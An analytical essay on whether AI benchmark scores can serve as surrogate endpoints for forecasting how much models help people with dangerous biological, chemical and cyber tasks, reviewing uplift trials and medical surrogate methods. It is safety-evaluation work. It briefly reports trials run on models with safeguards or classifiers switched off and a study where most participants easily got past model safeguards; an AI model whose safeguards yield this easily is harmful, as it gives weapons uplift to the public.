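Medical researchers usually test a surrogate by leaving out one trial, predicting its result from the others, and repeating this for every trial. *Progression-Free Survival and Time to Progression as Potential Surrogate Endpoints*, a review of treatments for small-cell lung cancer, reports that 13 of 14 results fell inside their 95% prediction intervals.

For AI models this check is too easy. It allows a trial from 2026 to help predict the result of a trial from 2024, but a developer forecasting a new model's uplift has only earlier trials. A new model also often scores higher than all its predecessors, so the forecast has to extrapolate beyond the existing data.

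The relationship between a surrogate and the outcome may also change over time. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that the trial-level R² for disease progression in advanced colorectal cancer was 0.98 in ten trials from a time when patients had few other options after progression, but 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. The drop is probably due in part to effective new treatments given after progression, which also affected how long patients lived. Not every surrogate gets worse. *Surrogacy of intermediate endpoints for overall survival in randomized controlled trials* found an R² of 0.46 for a type of soft-tissue cancer in trials published up to 2012 and 0.59 in later ones, though the intervals were wide and overlapped. Nobody can tell in advance whether the link between benchmarks and uplift will hold, so a builder has to test it on later models.

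A time-ordered test works like this:

1. Sort the trials by the date on which their results became available. A forecast from December 2025 could not have used the Boston laboratory trial, because its results came out in February 2026.
2. Fit the regression to the earliest few trials. Choose the benchmarks, the scale for U and any penalty using those trials alone.
3. Enter the next model's benchmark scores, and write down the forecast and its prediction interval before looking at the trial's result.
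4. Make two simple forecasts for comparison. "No change" repeats the most recent U, and "past average" is the mean of all earlier ones.
5. Compare the three forecasts with the result. Then add that trial to the training data and move on to the next.

A builder can easily cheat by accident at the second step. If they try 20 benchmarks on all the trials, keep the best one and then run the test with it, the later results have already influenced the forecasts.

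Here is an invented example with six trials on the same task, in which the surrogate is a straight line relating log U to a capability index:

| Trial | Index | Actual U | Surrogate | No change | Past average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1.2 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 110 | 1.6 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 120 | 1.5 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 130 | 2.4 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 140 | 2.6 | 2.68 | 2.40 | 1.68 |
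| 6 | 150 | 2.5 | 3.20 | 2.60 | 1.86 |

The surrogate's predictions were off by 0.47 on average, slightly worse than the 0.40 from repeating the last result but better than the 0.84 from using the past average. It did worse than repeating the last result even though the correlation between the index and U across all six trials is 0.92. Any two quantities that rise over time will correlate strongly, whether or not one helps predict the other.

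A common summary of such a test is the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the forecasts) / (sum of squared errors of the past average)

A value of 0 means that the forecasts are no better than the past average, and a negative value means they are worse. In the example, the surrogate has an out-of-sample R² of 0.60. The same formula gives 0.61 for "no change", so a builder should always report both. (Three forecasts are too few to say which method is really better.)

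"No change" is a fair comparison only when the latest trial used a task similar to the next trial's. If the latest trial took place in a laboratory and participants in the next one will write a plan, it makes more sense to repeat the last result from a written task.

### Holding out a developer and checking the intervals

Developers often run their own trials, with their own tasks and graders. If one developer has strong models and also uses tasks on which uplift is large, benchmark scores will seem to predict uplift better than they do. To check for this, a builder can leave out all of one developer's trials, fit the regression to the other developers' earlier trials, and forecast the results of the omitted trials. The builder then repeats this for each developer.

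*Assessment of Progression-Free Survival as a Surrogate End Point of Overall Survival*, a study of ovarian cancer, fitted its regression to 17 trials, then tested it on published results from 16 others whose sponsors had not supplied patient data. Such tests are less common than they should be. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* found that none of the studies it covered had tested their regression equations on outside data.

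The prediction intervals need a separate test. About 95% of results should fall inside 95% intervals, but checking this takes many trials. If the intervals really contained only 80% of results, five out of five trial results would still fall inside about a third of the time, and at least 13 out of 14 would do so about one time in five.

A builder can also get a perfect record by making the intervals very wide. *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer* predicted a hazard ratio for death of 0.53 in a Spanish trial, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.83. The actual ratio was 0.38, which is inside the interval, so the prediction counts as a success, although a treatment with a hazard ratio of 0.34 is far better than one with 0.83. An interval for U from 0.9 to 6 would probably contain the result too, but a developer could not base a release decision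 on it.

### Is the safe task a good stand-in for the dangerous one?

A regression that passed all these tests would forecast uplift on the tasks used in trials, which are themselves surrogates for dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether a safe task is a good enough surrogate.

They describe each task with 18 numbers. Four cover its mental demands, such as complexity and expertise. Six cover fields of knowledge, such as biology and programming. Four cover resources, such as tools and materials, and four cover risk, such as how easy the activity is to detect and how far the harm could spread. A formula then combines the numbers for two tasks into a similarity score:

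S = Σ wₖpₖtₖ / (Σ wₖpₖ × Σ wₖtₖ)

Here pₖ and tₖ are the values of feature k for the safe task and the dangerous one, and wₖ is the weight on that feature. A logistic curve converts S into the probability that the safe task is a valid stand-in:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example compares designing a way to make a harmless protein from mail-order materials with planning how to acquire biological materials that could be misused. They give the similarity of the two tasks (S) as 0.78 and the probability that they are a valid pair (P) as 0.88. The 0.88 depends on values of β₀ and β₁ (0.75 and 1.59) that they assumed for illustration, so it is not evidence that the stand-in works. With those values, even two tasks with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance of being a valid pair.

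Another problem is that the similarity score, S, depends on the overall size of its weights, so doubling every weight halves it. For the two tasks in the example, setting all 18 weights to 1 gives S = 0.06, while setting them all to 1/18 gives 1.08. The paper also does not list the weights behind its score of 0.78. Cosine similarity, a standard measure that doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, gives 0.90 with equal weights. Vaccaro and colleagues present the method as a starting point and say that experts and experiments should settle the details, so these faults can be fixed.

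Vaccaro and colleagues give two different standards for a "valid" stand-in. In the main text, they suggest that a safe task should predict results on similar tasks with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. In the appendix, they accept a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the safe task and uplift on the dangerous one, which is an R² of about 0.06, a quarter of the main-text threshold. Even an R² of 0.25 counts as poor on the lung cancer scale. With a correlation of 0.25, knowing the uplift on the safe task would reduce the typical error in predicting uplift on the dangerous one by only about 3%.

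Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the uplift. If people's uplift on the dangerous task were always three times their uplift on the safe one, the correlation would be 1, but a developer who used the safe result as the estimate would underestimate the dangerous uplift by a factor of three. A regression of dangerous-task uplift on safe-task uplift, with a prediction interval, would show the difference in size.

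However, that regression needs uplift results from the dangerous task, and nobody can collect those. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first showing that a safe task predicts results on other tasks similar to it. That would be useful evidence, but applying it to a dangerous task would still require judging how similar that task is to the safe ones.

Chained together, the two surrogates are weaker than either alone. Suppose benchmarks account for 60% of the variation in uplift on the safe task, and uplift on the safe task accounts for 25% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous one. If benchmarks provide no other information about the dangerous task, they account for only 15% of the variation there. Under the appendix's lower standard, the figure is about 4%.

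## Human trials of dangerous tasks and the data they provide

A regression surrogate can only learn from past trials, and there are few of them. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public studies of how much AI models help people with dangerous tasks. They give uplift ratios for five of the studies, nine ratios in all, and only OpenAI had published its data. For the other four studies, they give no figures and say only that the difference was not significant. If people in those four studies did about as well without the model as with it, a regression fitted only to the nine ratios will overestimate uplift.

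### The early trials

RAND, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot from the summer of 2023. Experts scored how viable each plan was, and teams with a chatbot did slightly worse on average (U = 0.94). Gupta and colleagues cite a p-value of 0.64, so the trial doesn't show an effect in either direction. With four to six teams per condition, it could only have detected a very large one. The chatbots were public versions that sometimes refused to help, so the 0.94 reflects their safeguards as well as their knowledge.

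OpenAI's study of GPT-4 was larger. Its 100 participants, half biologists with PhDs and half students, did written research tasks related to biological threats. The overall ratio of 1.15 was not significant. OpenAI scored accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and difficulty, so one ratio leaves out a lot. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was significant, but if experts do gain more than students, a regression on benchmark scores alone would miss the difference.

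Meta's study of Llama 3 is the only cyber trial on the list. Sixty-two employees tried one hacking challenge with the internet alone and then a different one with the model as well. Meta reported no significant gain and gave no figures. Practice on the first challenge could have improved results on the second even if the model was useless, so the lack of a significant gain is slightly stronger evidence that the model didn't help much. There seems to be no newer public cyber trial that gives scores with and without a model. A builder who wanted to fit a separate equation for cyberattacks, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, would therefore have no data to use.

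### Two results for the same model

Anthropic's results are the most useful for a surrogate because it has run two series of trials. In one series, the planning trials, participants draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial for the Claude 4 models. Each group had eight to ten people and up to two days. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The report also covers six other AI companies and lists no uplift trial for any of them, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials on older models.

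According to Vaccaro and colleagues, Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a significant U of 2.1 on this task. The card for the Claude 4 models, published three months later, gives 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.7 for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Opus 4. Of these three results, only the one for Opus 4 was significant.

The estimate of progress depends on whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift is taken as 2.1 or 1.5. With 2.1, Opus 4's uplift was 19% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and Sonnet 4's was lower. With 1.5, Opus 4's was 67% higher and Sonnet 4's was slightly higher. The 1.5 figure is probably the fairer baseline, because Anthropic reported it together with the results for the newer models.

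These two results also give a rough estimate of the noise in such trials. The natural logarithms of 2.1 and 1.5 differ by 0.34. If that is a typical difference between two trials of one model, the standard error of a single trial is 0.34/√2, or about 0.24, so a typical result is off by roughly a quarter. One pair of trials is very weak evidence, but trials are so rarely repeated that there is little other data.

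### Writing a protocol for a virus

In Anthropic's second series, participants write a protocol for producing a difficult virus, but nobody carries it out. Scientists have already published the procedure. Vaccaro and colleagues list a U of 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a later trial in this series in more detail. The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise. Six had only the internet, ten also had Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Each person had 16 hours over three days. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 points and counted critical failures, mistakes that would ruin the whole procedure. A protocol could have up to 18.

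People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6, and wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. No participant wrote a complete protocol. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, and each scored at least as well as the median participant who had used the model. So even people with doctoral-level training in biology added little, if anything, to what the model could do alone.

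The average scores appear in a chart, and secondary accounts of the chart differ. One gives 0.64 of the available points for people with Mythos Preview and 0.37 for the control group, which makes U 1.7. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, gives 0.27 for a control group. Both control figures may be right, because Anthropic's comparison also includes the earlier trial of Opus 4.5, which had its own control group.

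If that is the explanation, the best model in the series has a lower U than its predecessor. Opus 4.5's ratio of 1.97 and a control score of 0.27 imply that people with Opus 4.5 scored about 0.53. People with Mythos Preview scored 0.64, but they were up against a stronger control group:

| Participants with | Score | U if controls score 0.27 | U if controls score 0.37 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.53 | 1.97 | 1.4 |
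| Mythos Preview | 0.64 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Mythos Preview comes out ahead when both models are compared with the same control group, whichever group is used. It falls behind only when each model's score is divided by its own control group's score, which is how a builder would normally calculate U. The newer control group had only six people, so one or two good protocols could have raised its average considerably.

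The two trials also differed in length. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days to fit in their 16 hours, which might help explain why they made fewer critical failures (5.6) than participants with the newer Opus 4.6 (6.6). The difference could also be due to chance, because each group had ten people.

Anthropic ran the trial on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview because human trials take longer than automated tests. It then used automated tests to argue that the snapshot and the released model had comparable abilities. This simple use of a surrogate is much easier to defend for two snapshots of one model than for a new model that scores higher than any before it.

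### What Anthropic measured next

In a trial of a different task, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders judged the results to be in line with those of earlier model generations. Anthropic describes no control group, so this trial has no U. A surrogate would need separate equations for the two tasks to forecast an improvement on the virus protocol and none on the scenario from the same benchmark scores.

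Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes exercises with teams but does not list a virus-protocol trial. In one exercise, five teams of three worked on catastrophic scenarios and reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, although every plan had critical gaps. Participants' own reports of how much a model helped them cannot replace a comparison of their work with a control group's. For chemistry, Anthropic reports significant uplift over a control group with only the internet, but gives no scores.

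Another exercise paired each of six biologists with a person skilled at using AI models and asked each pair to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the pairs with a general microbiologist outscored all three pairs with a specialist. The pairs took 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. Counting 16 hours as two working days, that would be a speed-up of about 36 times. However, this figure relies on the graders' estimate because there was no control group working without AI.

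Anthropic may have good reasons for these changes, since results from teams with AI specialists are closer to what a capable group could achieve. But the changes leave a surrogate without further comparable results just as the models become more dangerous. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it again relied heavily on the judgement of small groups of experts.

### Large trials at a computer

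Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices, but most did only one task. Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds did the long virology and coding problems, and each usually had AI models either throughout or not at all. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the other six sets of questions over two months, switching between working with and without models. Switching cancels out differences in ability between people, but ten people are still a small sample of the public.

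Uplift varied enormously between tasks:

| Task set | Without models | With models | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| One of the coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Long virology problems | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

Everyone with AI access could choose from much the same models, so differences in benchmark scores cannot explain the sixfold range in U. The control group's score explains part of the range. The ratio was highest for virology troubleshooting, which had the lowest control score, and lowest for the long problems, which had the highest control score.

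Novices with models also beat experts without AI on some tasks. The novices scored 27.7% on virology troubleshooting, compared with 22.2% for the experts, and 41.3% on human pathogens, compared with 31.0%. The experts scored higher on molecular biology, with 32.5% compared with 25.3%. Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these comparisons may overstate how well the novices did relative to them.

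In the trial by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon, one group for each kind of weapon planned with a search engine, a second with an AI model, and a third with a search engine on the first day and the model on the next. The researchers could therefore measure how much the model helped people both write a plan and improve one. However, no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from having another day. To guard against this, the researchers counted a result as material only if they found both kinds of uplift. Each gain also had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the length of the scale.

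(The published group sizes add up to 531, although the paper reports 527 participants.)

Only radiological plans met the standard, and the quality of the model's instructions does not explain the difference. Experts rated the instructions as equivalent to an expert's or better in 69% of cases for chemical weapons and 68% for radiological ones. A benchmark that graded the instructions would therefore have given the two similar scores.

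Amazon then added safety training and updated its content filters. When it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Changes like these can reduce uplift without making a model worse at science exams, so a builder has to record which safeguards were active in each trial. Safeguards currently differ widely between trials. RAND's teams used public models, Anthropic's participants used versions without safeguards, and the Boston laboratory trial used models with their safety classifiers switched off. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with models reported no difficulty getting past the safeguards.

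### Trials in a laboratory

In Boston, Hong and colleagues tested whether people could complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). This gives a U of 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If one more person with a model had completed all three tasks, U would have been 0.99.

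The same trial offers several other numbers that a builder might use:

| Outcome | U | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, estimated from all the data | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated from all the data | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The estimates of 1.32 and 1.42 come from a statistical model that uses results from all five tasks in the trial. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Its estimates are more precise, so in a regression that weights trials by precision alone, the 1.42 would get more than three times the weight of the 0.79. But the 0.79 is the result for the outcome they had registered in advance. A builder should set a rule for choosing between such estimates before fitting anything, since choosing trial by trial would make it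 easy to pick the numbers that suit the benchmark.

There were signs that the models helped. On growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher among people with models for every step except finishing the DNA assembly.

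The Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues found a U of 3, in the opposite direction from the main Boston result, but it had only ten participants. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when three of the five people with o1 completed the work, compared with one of the four remaining in the control group. Some participants complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical significance, because people and settings vary too much. They would rather studies record in detail where participants get stuck and how they use the model. Such records could help explain uplift but would not provide the comparable ratios that a surrogate needs.

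### Why results at a computer are higher

The Boston participants used many of the same models as those in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The Zhang results imply a U of about 3.4, while the more favourable Boston estimate is 1.42, with an upper limit of 2.62. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed and says hands-on skill remains a barrier for people without training.

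Novices' difficulty in judging a model's answers probably contributed. People with models first requested materials sooner than the control group did, but they asked for the correct ones at a similar rate. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences.

Among the people who had models, those who used them heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. People with models and the control group both named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see the models as less helpful, while the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

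A chain of tasks also behaves differently from a set of questions. If a model makes people 25% more likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks, it nearly doubles their chance of completing all three (1.25³ ≈ 1.95), but if it helps with only one of them, that chance rises by only 25%. The first model to help with the DNA assembly could therefore raise uplift suddenly, even if benchmark scores had been rising steadily for years.

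These results mean that a surrogate fitted to written tasks could easily forecast far too much uplift in a laboratory. Its builder could add a term for laboratory work, but would have only two public trials to estimate it from, one with ten people and the other with nine successes. The results don't show that laboratory uplift will stay low, because the models tested in Boston are now over a year old, the participants had little training in using them, and the interval around the result is wide.

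### The trials side by side

The figures for RAND, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic's 2025 trials come from the review by Vaccaro and colleagues. All these trials except Meta's and the two in laboratories used written tasks. Separate groups worked with and without the model in all but Meta's trial, Amazon's and the one by Zhang and colleagues. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Trial | Task | People | AI model | Control score | Score with model | U |
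| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND | Attack plan | 15 teams | Models from summer 2023 | – | – | 0.94 |
| OpenAI | Research on biological threats | 100 | GPT-4 | – | – | 1.15 |
| Meta | Hacking challenge | 62 | Llama 3 | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, early 2025 | Weapon acquisition plan | – | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 2.1 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Weapon acquisition plan | 8–10 per group | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 1.5 |
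| | | | Sonnet 4 | – | – | 1.7 |
| | | | Opus 4 | – | – | 2.5 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Virus protocol | – | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 1.32 |
| | | – | Opus 4 | – | – | 1.82 |
| | | 21 | Opus 4.5 | 0.27 (probable) | 0.53 (implied) | 1.97 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Virus protocol | 18 | Mythos Preview | 0.37 | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight biology task sets | 57 | Several | 5% | 17% | 3.4 |
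| Los Alamos | Laboratory work | 10 | o1 | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Boston | Laboratory work | 153 | Several | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Amazon | Attack plans in four areas | 527 | One pre-release model | – | – | – |

A builder can't simply put the table's 13 ratios into one regression, because they come from different tasks, from people ranging from complete novices to biologists with PhDs, and from models with and without safeguards. The longest series on a single task, Anthropic's virus protocol, has four ratios.

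### A worked example

The first three ratios in that series are enough to illustrate how to fit and test a surrogate, although a line through two points is not reliable.

The predictor is METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly software work. METR's table of January 2026 gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 101 for Opus 4 and 320 for Opus 4.5. The line relates the logarithm of U to the logarithm of the horizon, and its slope comes from the two older models:

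slope = ln(1.82/1.32) / ln(101/60) = 0.32 / 0.52 = 0.62

With this slope, doubling the time horizon raises U by about 53%. The forecast for Opus 4.5 is:

U = 1.82 × (320/101)^0.62 ≈ 3.7

The measured ratio was 1.97, so the forecast was almost twice the result. Repeating the previous result would have given 1.82, only 0.15 too low. The exact time horizon makes little difference to the forecast, which would still be 3.2 if Opus 4.5's horizon were 20% shorter.

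The predictor is an obvious possible cause. The time horizon more than tripled between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but a model can get much better at long programming jobs without learning much more virology, so there is no reason to expect its ability to help someone write a virology protocol to grow at the same rate.

The score ceiling also contributed to the forecast error. If the control group for Opus 4.5 scored 0.27, a U of 3.7 would have required every participant with the model to write a perfect protocol. If the control groups in the older trials also scored 0.27, the three ratios correspond to scores of 0.36, 0.49 and 0.53. Fitting the log-odds of these scores, which keeps predicted scores below the maximum, lowers the forecast from 3.7 to 2.8 and removes about half of the error.

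The measured ratio could also have been lowered by the control group, which was new for Opus 4.5 and may have been more skilled or luckier than earlier ones. But this is unlikely to explain the whole forecast error. People with Opus 4.5 scored 0.53, so a U of 3.7 would have required the control group to score 0.14, about half its probable score.

Noise alone could explain the error. Suppose that each trial has a standard error of 0.24 on the log scale, the rough figure from the two planning trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that the errors are independent. The two older models are close together on the time-horizon scale, so small errors in their ratios make a large difference to the slope. The 95% prediction interval for Opus 4.5 then runs from about 0.6 to 24. The actual result of 1.97 is well inside it, as almost any plausible result would have been. (If the older models shared a control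 group, some of the error would cancel out and the interval would be narrower.)

The miss shows that two small trials are far too few to forecast a third, even when all three use the same task and come from the same developer. It is not strong evidence against surrogates in general.

A biology benchmark would be a more natural predictor, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model troubleshoots virology experiments, is an obvious candidate. Repeating the fit would require comparable VCT scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but the scores quoted from the 2026 system cards are for later models. Two of those models provide just enough data to draw a different line. According to *Section 2*, Opus 4.6 scored 0.483 on the VCT and people using it averaged 6.6 critical failures on the virus protocol, while Mythos Preview scored 0.574 and people using it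 averaged 4.3. On this line, a rise of ten percentage points on the VCT goes with about 2.5 fewer critical failures.

Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the VCT, so the line forecasts an average of 4.7 critical failures, slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Experts at Deloitte who tested both models thought Mythos 5 was more capable overall. A virus-protocol trial could have shown whether the benchmark or the experts' judgment was the better guide to uplift on that task, but Anthropic did not report one for Mythos 5.

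## Experiments that gave people several models on the same task

Trials of dangerous tasks rarely compare more than three models under the same conditions, so they provide little evidence about how uplift changes as models improve. Studies of ordinary work have compared far more, giving translators, programmers, consultants and members of the public models of different strengths for the same kinds of task. Their results are the best available evidence on the slope in a regression surrogate, which is how much more people gain when the model gets better.

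### Better models save people more time

In a 2024 experiment by Merali, 300 professional translators translated from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided, to measure their skill, and then five more with one of 13 models or, in the control group, with no AI. A text took about ten minutes without AI and just under seven with it. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators needed 12.3% less time, and their grades rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale.

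Translation times varied widely around this trend, with computing power and the translator's skill together explaining only about 15% of the variation. That figure is for individual translations, so it doesn't show how well computing power would predict a model's average effect. But the averages are noisy too, because each model had only about 20 translators.

Merali later ran a similar experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models, on tasks that took about 26 minutes. People with a model released one year later finished 8% sooner (p ≈ 0.04). Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of about 6%, which was half the figure for translation and not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31). Release date may be the better predictor because newer models also benefit from better training methods. Neither experiment tested whether benchmark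 scores predict the gain.

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, chose models for their benchmark scores. They gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some had no AI, and the others had one of seven models at four levels of strength, as a chatbot or as an autocomplete tool in the code editor. The last column of this table divides the control group's time by the time with the model, so a higher number means a larger gain:

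| Model, weakest first | Seconds per task | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 400 | – |
| CodeLlama-7b | 410 | 0.98 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 336 | 1.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 322 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o | 340 | 1.18 |

The weakest model did not help programmers, the next one did, and further improvements made little difference. Among the chatbots, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on the coding benchmark HumanEval, and its users were 22.8% faster than CodeLlama-7b's. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster.

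Mozannar and colleagues suggest that benchmark gains may stop being useful after a certain point, but their data are too noisy to establish this. The 95% interval for the 8.3% runs from −11.2% to 24.6%, so the second step could have helped as much as the first. They also tested GPT-4o later, without random assignment.

The result also depends on which outcome is measured. No model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed, perhaps because 35 minutes was too short. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports a similar finding in its title.

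### Better models don't always lead to better work

For dangerous tasks, the quality of the result usually matters more than the time it takes. Merali compared the two on tasks of analysis and writing, and had experts grade the models' own answers alongside people's. People without AI averaged 3.52 out of 7:

| | Model alone | People with the model | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker models | 3.3–3.7 | about 4.3 | 1.2 |
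| Strongest models | 5.0–6.0 | about 4.3 | 1.2 |

The models' own grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in computing power, but the grades of people using them did not rise (p ≈ 0.85). People improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. A forecast based on the model-alone score would have put U at about 1.7 for the strongest models, while a forecast that repeated the last result would have been almost exactly right.

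Merali suggests that people stop once they reach a fixed standard, but the payments make this hard to believe. A grade of 5 or more doubled pay from $15 to $30, so many people with a strong model could have earned the bonus by handing in its answer unchanged. Perhaps they couldn't tell how good the answer was, or never gave the model the whole task.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a smaller loss. It drew 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. In the main study, 650 online workers answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The two models differed in accuracy by 25 percentage points on their own, but the people using them differed by only 9 points, or 5 if they had to try each question themselves first.

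Two models are too few to estimate a slope, but the researchers could also check whether people did better on the questions the model answered more accurately. The correlation between the model's accuracy and its users' accuracy was about 0.45, whereas it would have been around 0.9 if people had been as accurate as the model on every question. The model's accuracy correlated even less (0.26 to 0.27) with people's improvement over their unaided accuracy, and that improvement is closer to what a surrogate has to predict.

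In some studies, people do worse with a strong model than without one. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might be the cause. Each person used either one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

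The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in under 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The published odds ratio implies a U of about 0.7. People using the models were no better or worse than the control group at choosing care.

All three models scored above 90% on naming conditions when working alone, so this experiment can't show whether a much better model would have helped people more. Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on these questions while its users scored below 20% in the experiment, and model and user scores were largely uncorrelated.

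These studies are consistent with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). People with AI generally outperformed people without it, but where the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone.

### How the help gets lost

Accuracy fell at two points in the medical conversations. First, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, although the models named one over 90% of the time when they had the full description. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the person's first message left out important information. Second, people had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and only 39% of the conditions in people's final answers were correct.

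Chang and colleagues found that in only 34% of conversations did people do what a benchmark assumes, which is to ask the question almost word for word and then submit the model's answer. They also looked at over 300 conversations in which the person got the answer wrong, even though GPT-4o had answered the same question correctly in all 50 tests on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36% of those conversations. Many people had asked a different or ambiguous question, for example by leaving out a number needed for the calculation.

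People working with a model can also do better than the model alone. They sometimes noticed its mistakes, especially with the weaker model, or asked questions in a way that led it to an answer it couldn't find by itself. Differences between models look smaller when people use them, because a badly put question can worsen a strong model's results more and a weak model makes more errors that people can catch.

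### Training can matter more than size

The 2025 study of persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 participants, far more than any other experiment of this kind. British adults discussed a political issue with a model for about nine minutes and rated their opinion before and after. The model was used to persuade them rather than to help them with a task, so their change of opinion isn't uplift in the usual sense. The study is useful because it separates the effect of a model's size from that of its post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a product.

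When the researchers gave models of different sizes identical post-training, persuasion rose by 1.83 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing power (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the increase was only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), which are thought to be much larger.

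The researchers then made a small model more persuasive without making it larger. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o. A benchmark score for the small model alone would not have reflected any of this increase.

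A model's behavior in conversation may be a better predictor. Among eight persuasion strategies, those that led models to make more factual claims also tended to be more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.76. The interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the result is promising but uncertain. But software can count the claims in a new model's conversations within hours. For biology, a similar measure might be how often a model asks a novice for missing details.

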